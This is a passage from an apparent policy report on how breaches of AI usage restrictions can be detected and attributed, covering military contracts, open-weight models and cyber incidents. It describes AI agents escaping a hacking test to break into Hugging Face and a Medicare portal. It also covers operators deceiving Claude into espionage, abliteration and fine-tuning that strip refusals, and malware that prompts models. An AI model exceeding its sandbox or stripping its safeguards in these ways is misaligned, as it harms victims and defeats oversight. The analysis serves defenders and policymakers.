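The chain of contracts makes such questions harder to answer. Anthropic's usage policy bound the companies that offered Claude on their platforms, and Michael's memorandum refers to terms in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. The contractor may know that a unit had access to Claude during a mission but not what the unit asked. The unit knows what it asked, but it may have no contract with Anthropic, and secrecy rules may forbid everyone involved from answering.

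Even a confirmed report that Claude "was used in the raid" would not establish a breach of Anthropic's two bans. The model might have summarised weather forecasts, translated intercepted messages or picked a target. The bans would not have covered summarising forecasts, and they would have covered translation only if the messages came from mass surveillance of Americans.

A contract could replace the informal question with one agreed in advance. After an operation, a cleared person at the provider could ask a named official whether the model's output had directed a weapon without an officer's decision, and the official would have 30 days to answer in writing. The provider would still have to rely on the customer's word, but it would not need to call anyone during the operation, and a specific written answer would be easier to disprove later than a failure to answer.

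### OpenAI's claim to verify its limits independently

Under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI runs the service itself. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that its red lines are respected because the deployment is cloud-only, it uses its own classifiers, and cleared staff are "in the loop". It also says that it keeps full discretion over its safeguards and is not supplying a model without safety training.

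If this description is accurate, OpenAI is much better placed to monitor use than Anthropic was. Every request passes through a service OpenAI operates, so it can see how many copies of its model are running for the Pentagon and update a classifier when it discovers a new form of misuse. It could also help enforce its promise about the NSA by refusing to open accounts for the agency.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which the news site The Information later published. He ran a competitor that had lost the Pentagon's business the same day, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI's own statement contains better reasons to doubt the safeguards.

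The safeguards appear in OpenAI's description of the agreement but not in the contract clauses it published. Those clauses do not mention classifiers, stored logs or OpenAI's staff, though the unpublished parts may well cover all three. Without seeing those parts, an outsider cannot tell whether the Pentagon could insist on a looser classifier, or whether OpenAI may keep a suspicious prompt long enough to investigate it. The wording matters because the Pentagon, in a document that has been released, asked for "minimal refusal rates", a term OpenAI says it rejected.

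OpenAI does not explain what its staff do "in the loop" either. Suppose the Pentagon sends 100,000 requests a day, and ten cleared employees each read one a minute for eight hours. They would read 4,800, or less than 5 per cent. They would have to check the rest with classifiers, which are poor at distinguishing targeting from other military analysis.

The employees may also find it hard to report misuse. OpenAI says its engineers will help the government, so some of them might have to report misuse of a system they helped the customer build. The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them, and they may not be free to describe a classified breach to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. In its own case, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that any of its cleared engineers who worked on a deployed model would get their access solely from the Pentagon and work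 under the Pentagon's oversight. OpenAI's statement gives no reason to think its staff would have more freedom.

"Independently" is therefore too strong. OpenAI can probably monitor the text of requests without asking the Pentagon each time, but it would need the Pentagon's approval records to check compliance with the limit on autonomous weapons.

### Checks a contract could provide

In its brief, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have addressed its concerns with narrower measures, such as acceptance tests, limits on deployment for particular missions, and controls tied to specific uses. Anthropic proposed these to protect the customer. A contract could also include checks on whether the customer follows the provider's restriction on use, even where the provider cannot see the network.

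The contract could require the customer to log every prompt, answer and risk score, keep the logs for a fixed period, and show them to a cleared auditor on request. If the system numbers the entries consecutively, the auditor can find deletions without reading any secret text. For example, if the last entry number the customer reports rises from 4,000,000 to 4,070,000 in a week, that week's log should contain 70,000 entries. If the auditor finds only 69,400, then 600 are missing. An administrator could replace an incriminating entry without changing the count, so the customer should also hand over a hash of the file each week, which would let the auditor detect later edits. Neither measure would reveal a second copy of the model running elsewhere with its logging switched off.

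With an **expiring licence**, the model stops working unless the provider renews it, say every 90 days. This is possible even on a disconnected network, because someone can bring the renewal in on a disk. The provider can refuse to issue the renewal until an audit is complete. But the customer controls the machine's clock and could set it back, unless tamper-resistant hardware keeps the time. A customer that could extract the model's weights could also run them in software that doesn't check for a licence.

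More seriously, expiry would give the provider the same power over operations that the Pentagon objected to. When the government ordered an end to its use of Claude, it allowed itself up to six months to switch. A military might accept a licence with a similar grace period, but a customer in breach could then keep using the model for six months. The provider would also struggle to confirm afterwards that the model had been removed. In March 2026 the Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, and Anthropic had no technical means of checking whether they did.

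The hardware could produce a statement, called an attestation, confirming that the agreed model, logging tool and classifiers were all in place. On a disconnected network, someone would have to physically carry this statement off the network. Attestation would cover only the machines that produced a statement, and it would not show what anyone used the model for.

An **inspector general**, an official who investigates a department from within, could learn the most, because the records that a provider lacks may be on the same classified network as the model's log. The inspector general's cleared staff could compare target assessments with strike approvals, or an attack on a foreign network with the order that authorised it. Of these checks, this is the only one that can examine military targeting directly, and it also works well for cyber operations.

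An inspector general is not independent of the government, however. Under the US Inspector General Act, the head of the Pentagon can stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides that national security requires it, though the inspector general must then inform Congress. The findings may also be secret, and then neither the provider nor another government would learn of a breach. A contract could require a short unclassified answer on whether the uses examined had complied. The provider would then have grounds to end the contract if it were told of a breach, although it would have to take a report of compliance on trust.

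## What can be checked once model weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with its developer, so there may be no contract like those that can give auditors access to classified networks. They copy the parameters from a public site such as Hugging Face and run them on their own machines. The developer can attach a licence that bans certain uses but cannot watch for breaches. The best-known cases of military use came to light because journalists and researchers read public documents.

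### What disappears after a download

If a criminal group asks a closed model for help attacking a hospital's network, the provider may spot the requests and suspend the account. In an emergency, the provider can switch the model off for everyone.

A group that downloads an open model and runs it on its own server usually needs no account with the developer, so the developer has none to suspend. The download site may record a username or an internet address, but not how the group uses the model. The group's requests go to its own server, which keeps a log only if the group chooses to have one. The developer's classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they never receive the text. The developer can remove the model from its own page, but the group keeps its copy and can pass it on.

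A developer can still withdraw a closed model after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model already on thousands of private disks.

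A model with public weights keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them. One method, abliteration, alters the parameters so that the model stops refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of these models may have few users, but the number of listings suggests that a newcomer could download one instead of altering a model themselves.

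Some open models need little alteration to be misused. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If Moonshot later improved the safeguards, the improvement would reach only people who chose to download the new version.

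### What outsiders can still see

| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Which versions are popular | Who runs the model and why; copies that users pass on privately |
| Hosting companies' logs | The customer and the requests, if the host keeps them | Anyone running their own copy |
| Records of rented computers | The customer and how hard the machines worked | The text, and usually which model was running |
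| Research papers | Who adapted a model, and for what purpose | Secret work; whether anyone used the result |
| Procurement notices | What an organisation wanted to buy | Secret purchases; whether the supplier delivered |
| Leaks | Potentially anything | Whatever the source did not know or could not copy |

Download counts are the easiest of these to find and the least useful. GLM-5.3 is an open model from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Its smaller Flash version gets almost five times as many downloads as the main one, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That doesn't show how much each version is used, because one download can supply a thousand machines and an automated test might fetch the same file every night.

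Companies that host open models can see much more. They run the models on their own servers and sell access through an API, so they can check customers, keep text and use classifiers just as a closed provider can. Malware that sends its requests to a hosted open model may also leave an account for investigators to trace. A host's bills would probably reveal less than a closed provider's, because few accountants would question such small charges. In AISI's tests, an attack on a simulated company network using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model, at advertised prices.

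The largest open models need hardware that an ordinary user doesn't have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. If each takes half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company renting out that many chips might notice the customer, but the November 2026 US rule on remote access applies only at roughly 750 chips. Smaller models need much less. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, can run on a pair of high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

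### How military use of Llama and DeepSeek came to light

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's open model Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on the paper that November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They also found a paper by researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer, who had used Llama 2 to develop strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

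Meta's terms at the time banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. The breach was unusually easy to establish, because the ban covered military use in general and the researchers had described their purpose in print. A ban on targeting alone would have been harder to apply, because the researchers built ChatBIT to process intelligence and provide reliable information for operational decisions, which might not include choosing targets.

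It is also unclear how much the breach mattered. The paper did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with only 100,000 military dialogue records. She had an interest in playing down the breach, but the figure she cited was the one the researchers had reported.

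The evidence on DeepSeek comes mainly from procurement notices. Taiwan News relayed a Reuters count of about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that named DeepSeek's models in 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months on a PLA platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build the tools.

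Some procurement documents describe a model's intended use in more detail than a provider's log might. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In one, the PLA requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In another, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training range that combined DeepSeek with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A PLA laboratory requested 16 H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

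A tender is a request and doesn't show that anything was delivered. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledge that public notices can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek, which is some evidence of actual use, though aircraft research is very different from choosing targets.

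The notices also don't show what DeepSeek itself did. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). That may be true, but a contractor can download an open model and install it for an army without asking the developer. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, and Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen (DroneXL, 2025).

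In all these cases, outsiders found the evidence because the users had published it, not through the developer's monitoring. An army can stop publishing tenders, and a group working on a biological weapon would never publish evidence of its work. Anthropic was able to detect people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development because their requests passed through its own system, and it banned and reported their accounts.

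### What open-weight licences prohibit

Current licences for leading open models are mostly concerned with competition from other companies that sell access to the model.

| Model | Notable conditions | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2024 terms) | No military use, espionage or weapons development | Evidence of the user's purpose |
| Muse Spark Open | Groups with over $20 million in annual revenue need a separate licence before selling API access | Accounts and a product on sale |
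| Kimi K3 | Some hosting businesses need a separate agreement; large products must carry Moonshot's branding | A product on sale |
| GLM-5.3 | Extra condition for hosting businesses in groups with over $10 billion in annual revenue | Accounts and a product on sale |
| DeepSeek's models | Few conditions; no revenue limit on hosting | Rarely relevant |

The commercial conditions are much easier to check than Llama's ban, because a company that sells access has to advertise it. But they don't address the three test cases. Kimi K3's commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, such as an air force running the model on its own network for its own officers.

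GLM-5.3's licence is almost word for word the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no list of banned uses. DeepSeek also uses MIT-style terms. A military unit can use a model for military purposes under such terms without breaching the licence. Terms can change from one release to the next, so an examiner needs to check the licence for the exact version before calling any use a breach.

No developer appears to have enforced a military or weapons clause in an open-weight licence. Meta responded publicly to ChatBIT by calling it unauthorised. A lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would probably have failed, and a judgment would not have erased existing copies of the model. Such a clause might have more effect on a Western defence contractor, because courts can seize its assets and its lawyers check licence terms.

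### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are only months behind closed ones, according to recent estimates, so a restriction enforced only on closed models would not keep the most dangerous capabilities under supervision for long.

| Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability, AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
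| Cyber capability, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber capability, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its general estimate on an index that combines many tests. The average gap since January 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capability, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

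AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best US models by July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while they averaged 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

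The October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two cyber figures don't show that the gap has widened since July. Interconnects points out that standardised tests often run models without the software tools they were trained to use, so both figures could also be wrong about practical use.

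Suppose a closed model first becomes able to carry out some kind of cyberattack in January, and its provider blocks all such requests. On AISI's figures, an open model could carry out the same kind of attack between May and August. A browser maker that fixes flaws in weeks could prepare in that time, but it is too short for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years. Even a company that fixes flaws quickly can be exposed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

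The gap matters less for military targeting, because translating messages or identifying vehicles doesn't require the newest model. The ChatBIT researchers used a small version of Llama 2. For biological weapons, the gap could matter a great deal, but AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

Open models also make a closed provider's records harder to interpret. If Anthropic banned half as many accounts for cyber misuse next year, its safeguards might have deterred attackers, or the attackers might have switched to GLM-5.3.

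### The case for releasing weights anyway

AISI lists several advantages of open models. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. A defence ministry that shared the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic would value that reliability highly. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

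Public weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models are currently a greater risk than the models themselves, because the restrictions would harm innovation and liberty.

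Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* objected that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders. Giving vetted defenders access to a closed model could solve much of that problem, although a victim of OpenAI's agents might reasonably not want to depend on OpenAI's approval. The best argument against releasing weights is that release can't be undone, whereas a provider that finds its closed model too dangerous can withdraw it the same day. There is therefore a strong case for testing a model's most dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights.

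### Substitutes for monitoring

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study of language models, tested whether this kind of filtering still works when someone deliberately retrains the model on dangerous biology. It reported that the filtered models appeared to resist more retraining than earlier studies had attempted.

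Someone who has the data excluded from training can still restore some of the capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous capabilities by retraining it on the excluded genomes. The study trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost capabilities. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger language models, though their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

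Filtering training data works best against biological weapons, because a developer can remove a fairly narrow body of knowledge. Removing everything useful for a cyberattack would damage the model far more, since much of that is ordinary programming, and there is almost nothing to remove for targeting.

Developers have also tried to make refusals survive retraining, with poor results so far. Retraining on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and even harmless retraining can weaken them, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which tests models against several kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reports that simple attacks can get past defenses against such retraining.

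Public weights make these safeguards easier to check. Anyone with enough computing power, including another government, can download the model, retrain it on dangerous material and see how long the safeguards last. A restriction could therefore require that restoring a banned capability take at least a stated amount of computing. An inspector could test this without seeing any user's requests, but would have to repeat the test as retraining methods improved.

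In a **staged release**, the developer first offers the model only through its own API, where it can log requests and ban users, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, so the public had at most a few days' warning. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai conceded it would not be able to control how people modified the model after release. A stage of several months would give defenders more time, provided that no competitor released a similar model first.

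Governments could also require hosting companies to verify customers, run classifiers and keep logs for open models. This would change current practice at AWS, for example, which exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the rule under which it keeps flagged traffic from the closed ones. Legislators could use the definition of a hosting business in GLM-5.3's licence, which is one that gives third parties access to the model with meaningful control over what they put into it. They would have to drop the licence's $10 billion revenue threshold so that attackers couldn't avoid the rules by choosing a small host, though attackers could still choose a host in another country.

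Such a duty would catch some people who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack and can't run a large model themselves. It would probably miss armies, since most of the PLA documents on AI chips that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the buyer's own premises.

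## Tracing an operation to a model and an operator

A hospital that finds an intruder on its network may have some malware, a list of commands the intruder ran and a few internet addresses, but it won't have an account name or a log of prompts. To show that someone broke a ban on autonomous cyber operations, investigators have to work back from these traces to an AI model, and then to whoever was using it. They have to answer four questions, and different organisations hold the evidence for each.

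| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operation use AI? | Speed and number of actions; prompts inside malware; traffic to an AI service | Victim; security companies |
| Which model? | Model name in the code; request log; style of the output | Provider or hosting company; anyone with a copy of the malware |
| Which account or machine? | API keys, sign-in records, payment details, internet addresses | Provider or hosting company; only the operator, if they ran their own copy |
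| Which person or state? | Identity checks, reuse of known servers and methods, choice of targets, informants, confessions | Police and intelligence agencies; security companies; sometimes the provider |

Tracing an API key to an account doesn't establish who carried out an attack, because someone may have stolen the key from an owner who knows nothing about it. Even if investigators correctly name the hacker, they may not know whether he works for a government.

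### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which was using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Because the attackers were its own customers, Anthropic had an advantage that most victims lack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The deception worked for a while, but the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

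The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. A provider's log is unreliable evidence of whether an intrusion succeeded, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An examiner would want each victim to confirm the break-in from its own records.

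Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to Claude. It inferred this from the pattern of requests, which at peak times arrived several times a second, and from the large volume of data going in relative to the text coming out. This is good evidence that software was sending the requests and that nobody was reading each answer, but it is a weak basis for a percentage because Anthropic doesn't define what it counted as work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples was between 1 and 14 per cent.

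The percentage also seems to exclude the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had to build the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the system (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). During the attacks, people also approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The campaign would therefore breach a ban on cyber operations conducted with little human direction, but perhaps not a ban on those conducted without human approval.

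Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Its full report gives no reasons, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

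The working hours are the weakest of these clues. Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines share China's time zone, and anyone can keep to another country's office hours. Overlapping infrastructure is more persuasive, but outsiders can assess it only if they see it. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested they wanted publicity. That choice would also fit a group imitating Chinese hackers, so the undisclosed evidence matters more.

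Critics complained that nobody else could check Anthropic's report. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own records, such as an attacker's internet addresses. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other possible victims therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution at the time.

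Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those defenders, but a government that didn't receive the indicators can rely only on Anthropic's statements. Anthropic is a credible source on how Claude was used, since it ran the model and held the log. Its public evidence against China is much weaker, and another government would need to see the private evidence before accusing China of breaking an agreement.

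### Malware that carries its own prompts

Outsiders can sometimes establish, without the provider's help, that an attacker used AI. In July 2025 Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported a program it named LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government bodies while posing as a ministry official. SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, reported in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) that LameHug used a language model to write its commands.

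LameHug's code contained prompts for one-line Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from the user's folders. LameHug then ran whatever the model returned. The code also included the model's name, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that LameHug reached through Hugging Face's API. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, says it was the first malware the group had seen querying a language model in a live operation.

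The account behind the requests is less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks LameHug probably used stolen API keys, which Hugging Face calls tokens. An analysis in the AI Incident Database describes about 270 tokens. But Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* says nobody has established whether the program carried a token, and notes that Hugging Face's free tier requires no credit card. The account records would lead investigators to more victims if the attackers stole the tokens, but may contain little more than an email address if they signed up for free accounts.

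Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* points out that malware that calls a hosted model probably leaves a log with the AI service. Such a log could be very useful for finding infected computers but would be less useful for finding the attackers. The LameHug malware, for example, sent its requests from victims' machines, so the log would show the victims' internet addresses.

CERT-UA linked LameHug to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, with "moderate confidence". Later sources make the attribution without that qualification, including MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. That entry draws on earlier reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. LameHug's use of Qwen could hardly have helped with the attribution, since anyone can use that model.

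Google found another such program, PromptFlux, by searching VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, for code that contacted its Gemini model (Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025)). PromptFlux contained an API key and prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would miss it. Because Google runs Gemini, it could disable the associated accounts and services, but it did not attribute PromptFlux to a particular group. It said only that the file names suggested a financial motive. The code requested "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", a label for whichever release was current, so an examiner would need the date of each request to work out which version was used.

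For *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for API keys and text that looked like prompts. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. A key doesn't make a file malicious, so they used a language model to judge the intent of the prompts. The search uncovered MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known LLM-enabled malware. The provider that issued a key can look up the account behind it, but only if somebody uploads the file and the provider still has the records.

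### PromptLock

A program that runs its own copy of a model leaves no such account. In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a program for running models locally.

PromptLock turned out to be a university prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University and lead author of *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), said his team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware*, it was initially believed to be criminal malware because ESET found it without knowing where it came from. However, ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) says that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real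 attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished.

ESET had the complete prompts and the name of the model. Its only clue to the malware's author was that a user in the United States had uploaded the file, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. That clue was weak because victims and security researchers upload malware too. ESET learned who had written it when the university team got in touch, which a criminal gang would not have done.

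The model writes different attack code each time PromptLock runs, so two victims could not link their cases by comparing that code. Comparing the prompts would work better, because they are fixed in the program. But an attacker who keeps the prompts on a separate server can change them at any time.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. The company was confident that AI was used because it had a log of more than 17,000 events spread across many short-lived computing environments, but it could not identify the model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the model might have been a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one without restrictions.

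The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, so Hugging Face could not obtain samples of that model's output for comparison.

The agents got in with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, including 14 in one public dataset. An investigator who started with the account holders would therefore have questioned people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents also sent some requests through an outside screenshot service, so the internet addresses in those records belonged to a company that had not planned the attack.

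OpenAI connected the breach at Hugging Face to suspicious activity on its own network by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. It noticed the activity on 19 July, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI.

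A shared list of compromised credentials or OpenAI's own alerts might have revealed the connection sooner. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring had detected agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test but decided not to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

Hugging Face also corrected part of its account on 30 July, saying that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had played no part in OpenAI's use of it (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). An unknown third party had set up some of the testing software outside OpenAI and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another project. Names in a log are easy to copy, so investigators should verify them.

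OpenAI allowed more outside scrutiny than Anthropic had with GTG-1002. Two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining how the agents behaved. Their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could not give the same assurance about the warning signs in May and June.

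It is also hard to say who was responsible for the attack. OpenAI ran the agents but says it did not intend them to attack anyone. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) imagined the same attack by a Chinese company's model and predicted an international crisis. Such a reaction would be premature if the only evidence were the model's country of origin. In the LameHug case, for example, Russian hackers apparently used a Chinese model against Ukraine. A government accusing another state would need evidence that the state ordered the operation, or at least knew about it and let it continue.

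OpenAI took much longer to discover that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal in Australia on 18 June 2026. It found out in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Many providers would have deleted an ordinary customer's requests by then. OpenAI was also tracing its own agents on systems it controlled, and an outside attacker using a stolen key or a private copy of a model would be harder to find.

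### Identifying a model from its outputs

Without logs or the original malware, investigators may try to identify the model from its output. Each model tends to repeat certain phrases, ways of laying out lists and ways of commenting on code. To build a fingerprinting tool, researchers collect many answers from each candidate model and train a classifier to identify which model produced each answer.

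The method works best when investigators can still query the system. For example, if a criminal group runs a fraudulent chatbot, investigators can send it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those of known models. After a break-in, investigators usually have only whatever text the attacker left behind.

A classifier's reported accuracy can mislead when the text comes from a model it wasn't trained on. Suppose a tool correctly identifies the source of 95 per cent of long, unedited answers from ten models. Given text from an eleventh, it will still name one of the ten unless its designers let it answer "none of these". For this reason, a tool trained only on public models would have named the wrong model for most of the Hugging Face attack.

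Short outputs are also hard to trace, because different models may give the same answer. LameHug, for example, asked for one-line commands, and there are few ways to tell Windows to copy a folder. An attacker can edit the text or ask a second model to rewrite it. Retraining an open model changes how it writes, and a model trained on another model's outputs may end up writing like that model. If the distillation that Anthropic alleges took place, text from a Chinese model could look somewhat like Claude's.

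### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a provider adds deliberately. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before it chooses the next token. It then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In ordinary text, about half will be green. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the test score is

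*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

A higher score means that chance is a less likely explanation. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 70 per cent.

| Text | Green tokens | Score (*z*) | Chance that unmarked text would score at least as high |
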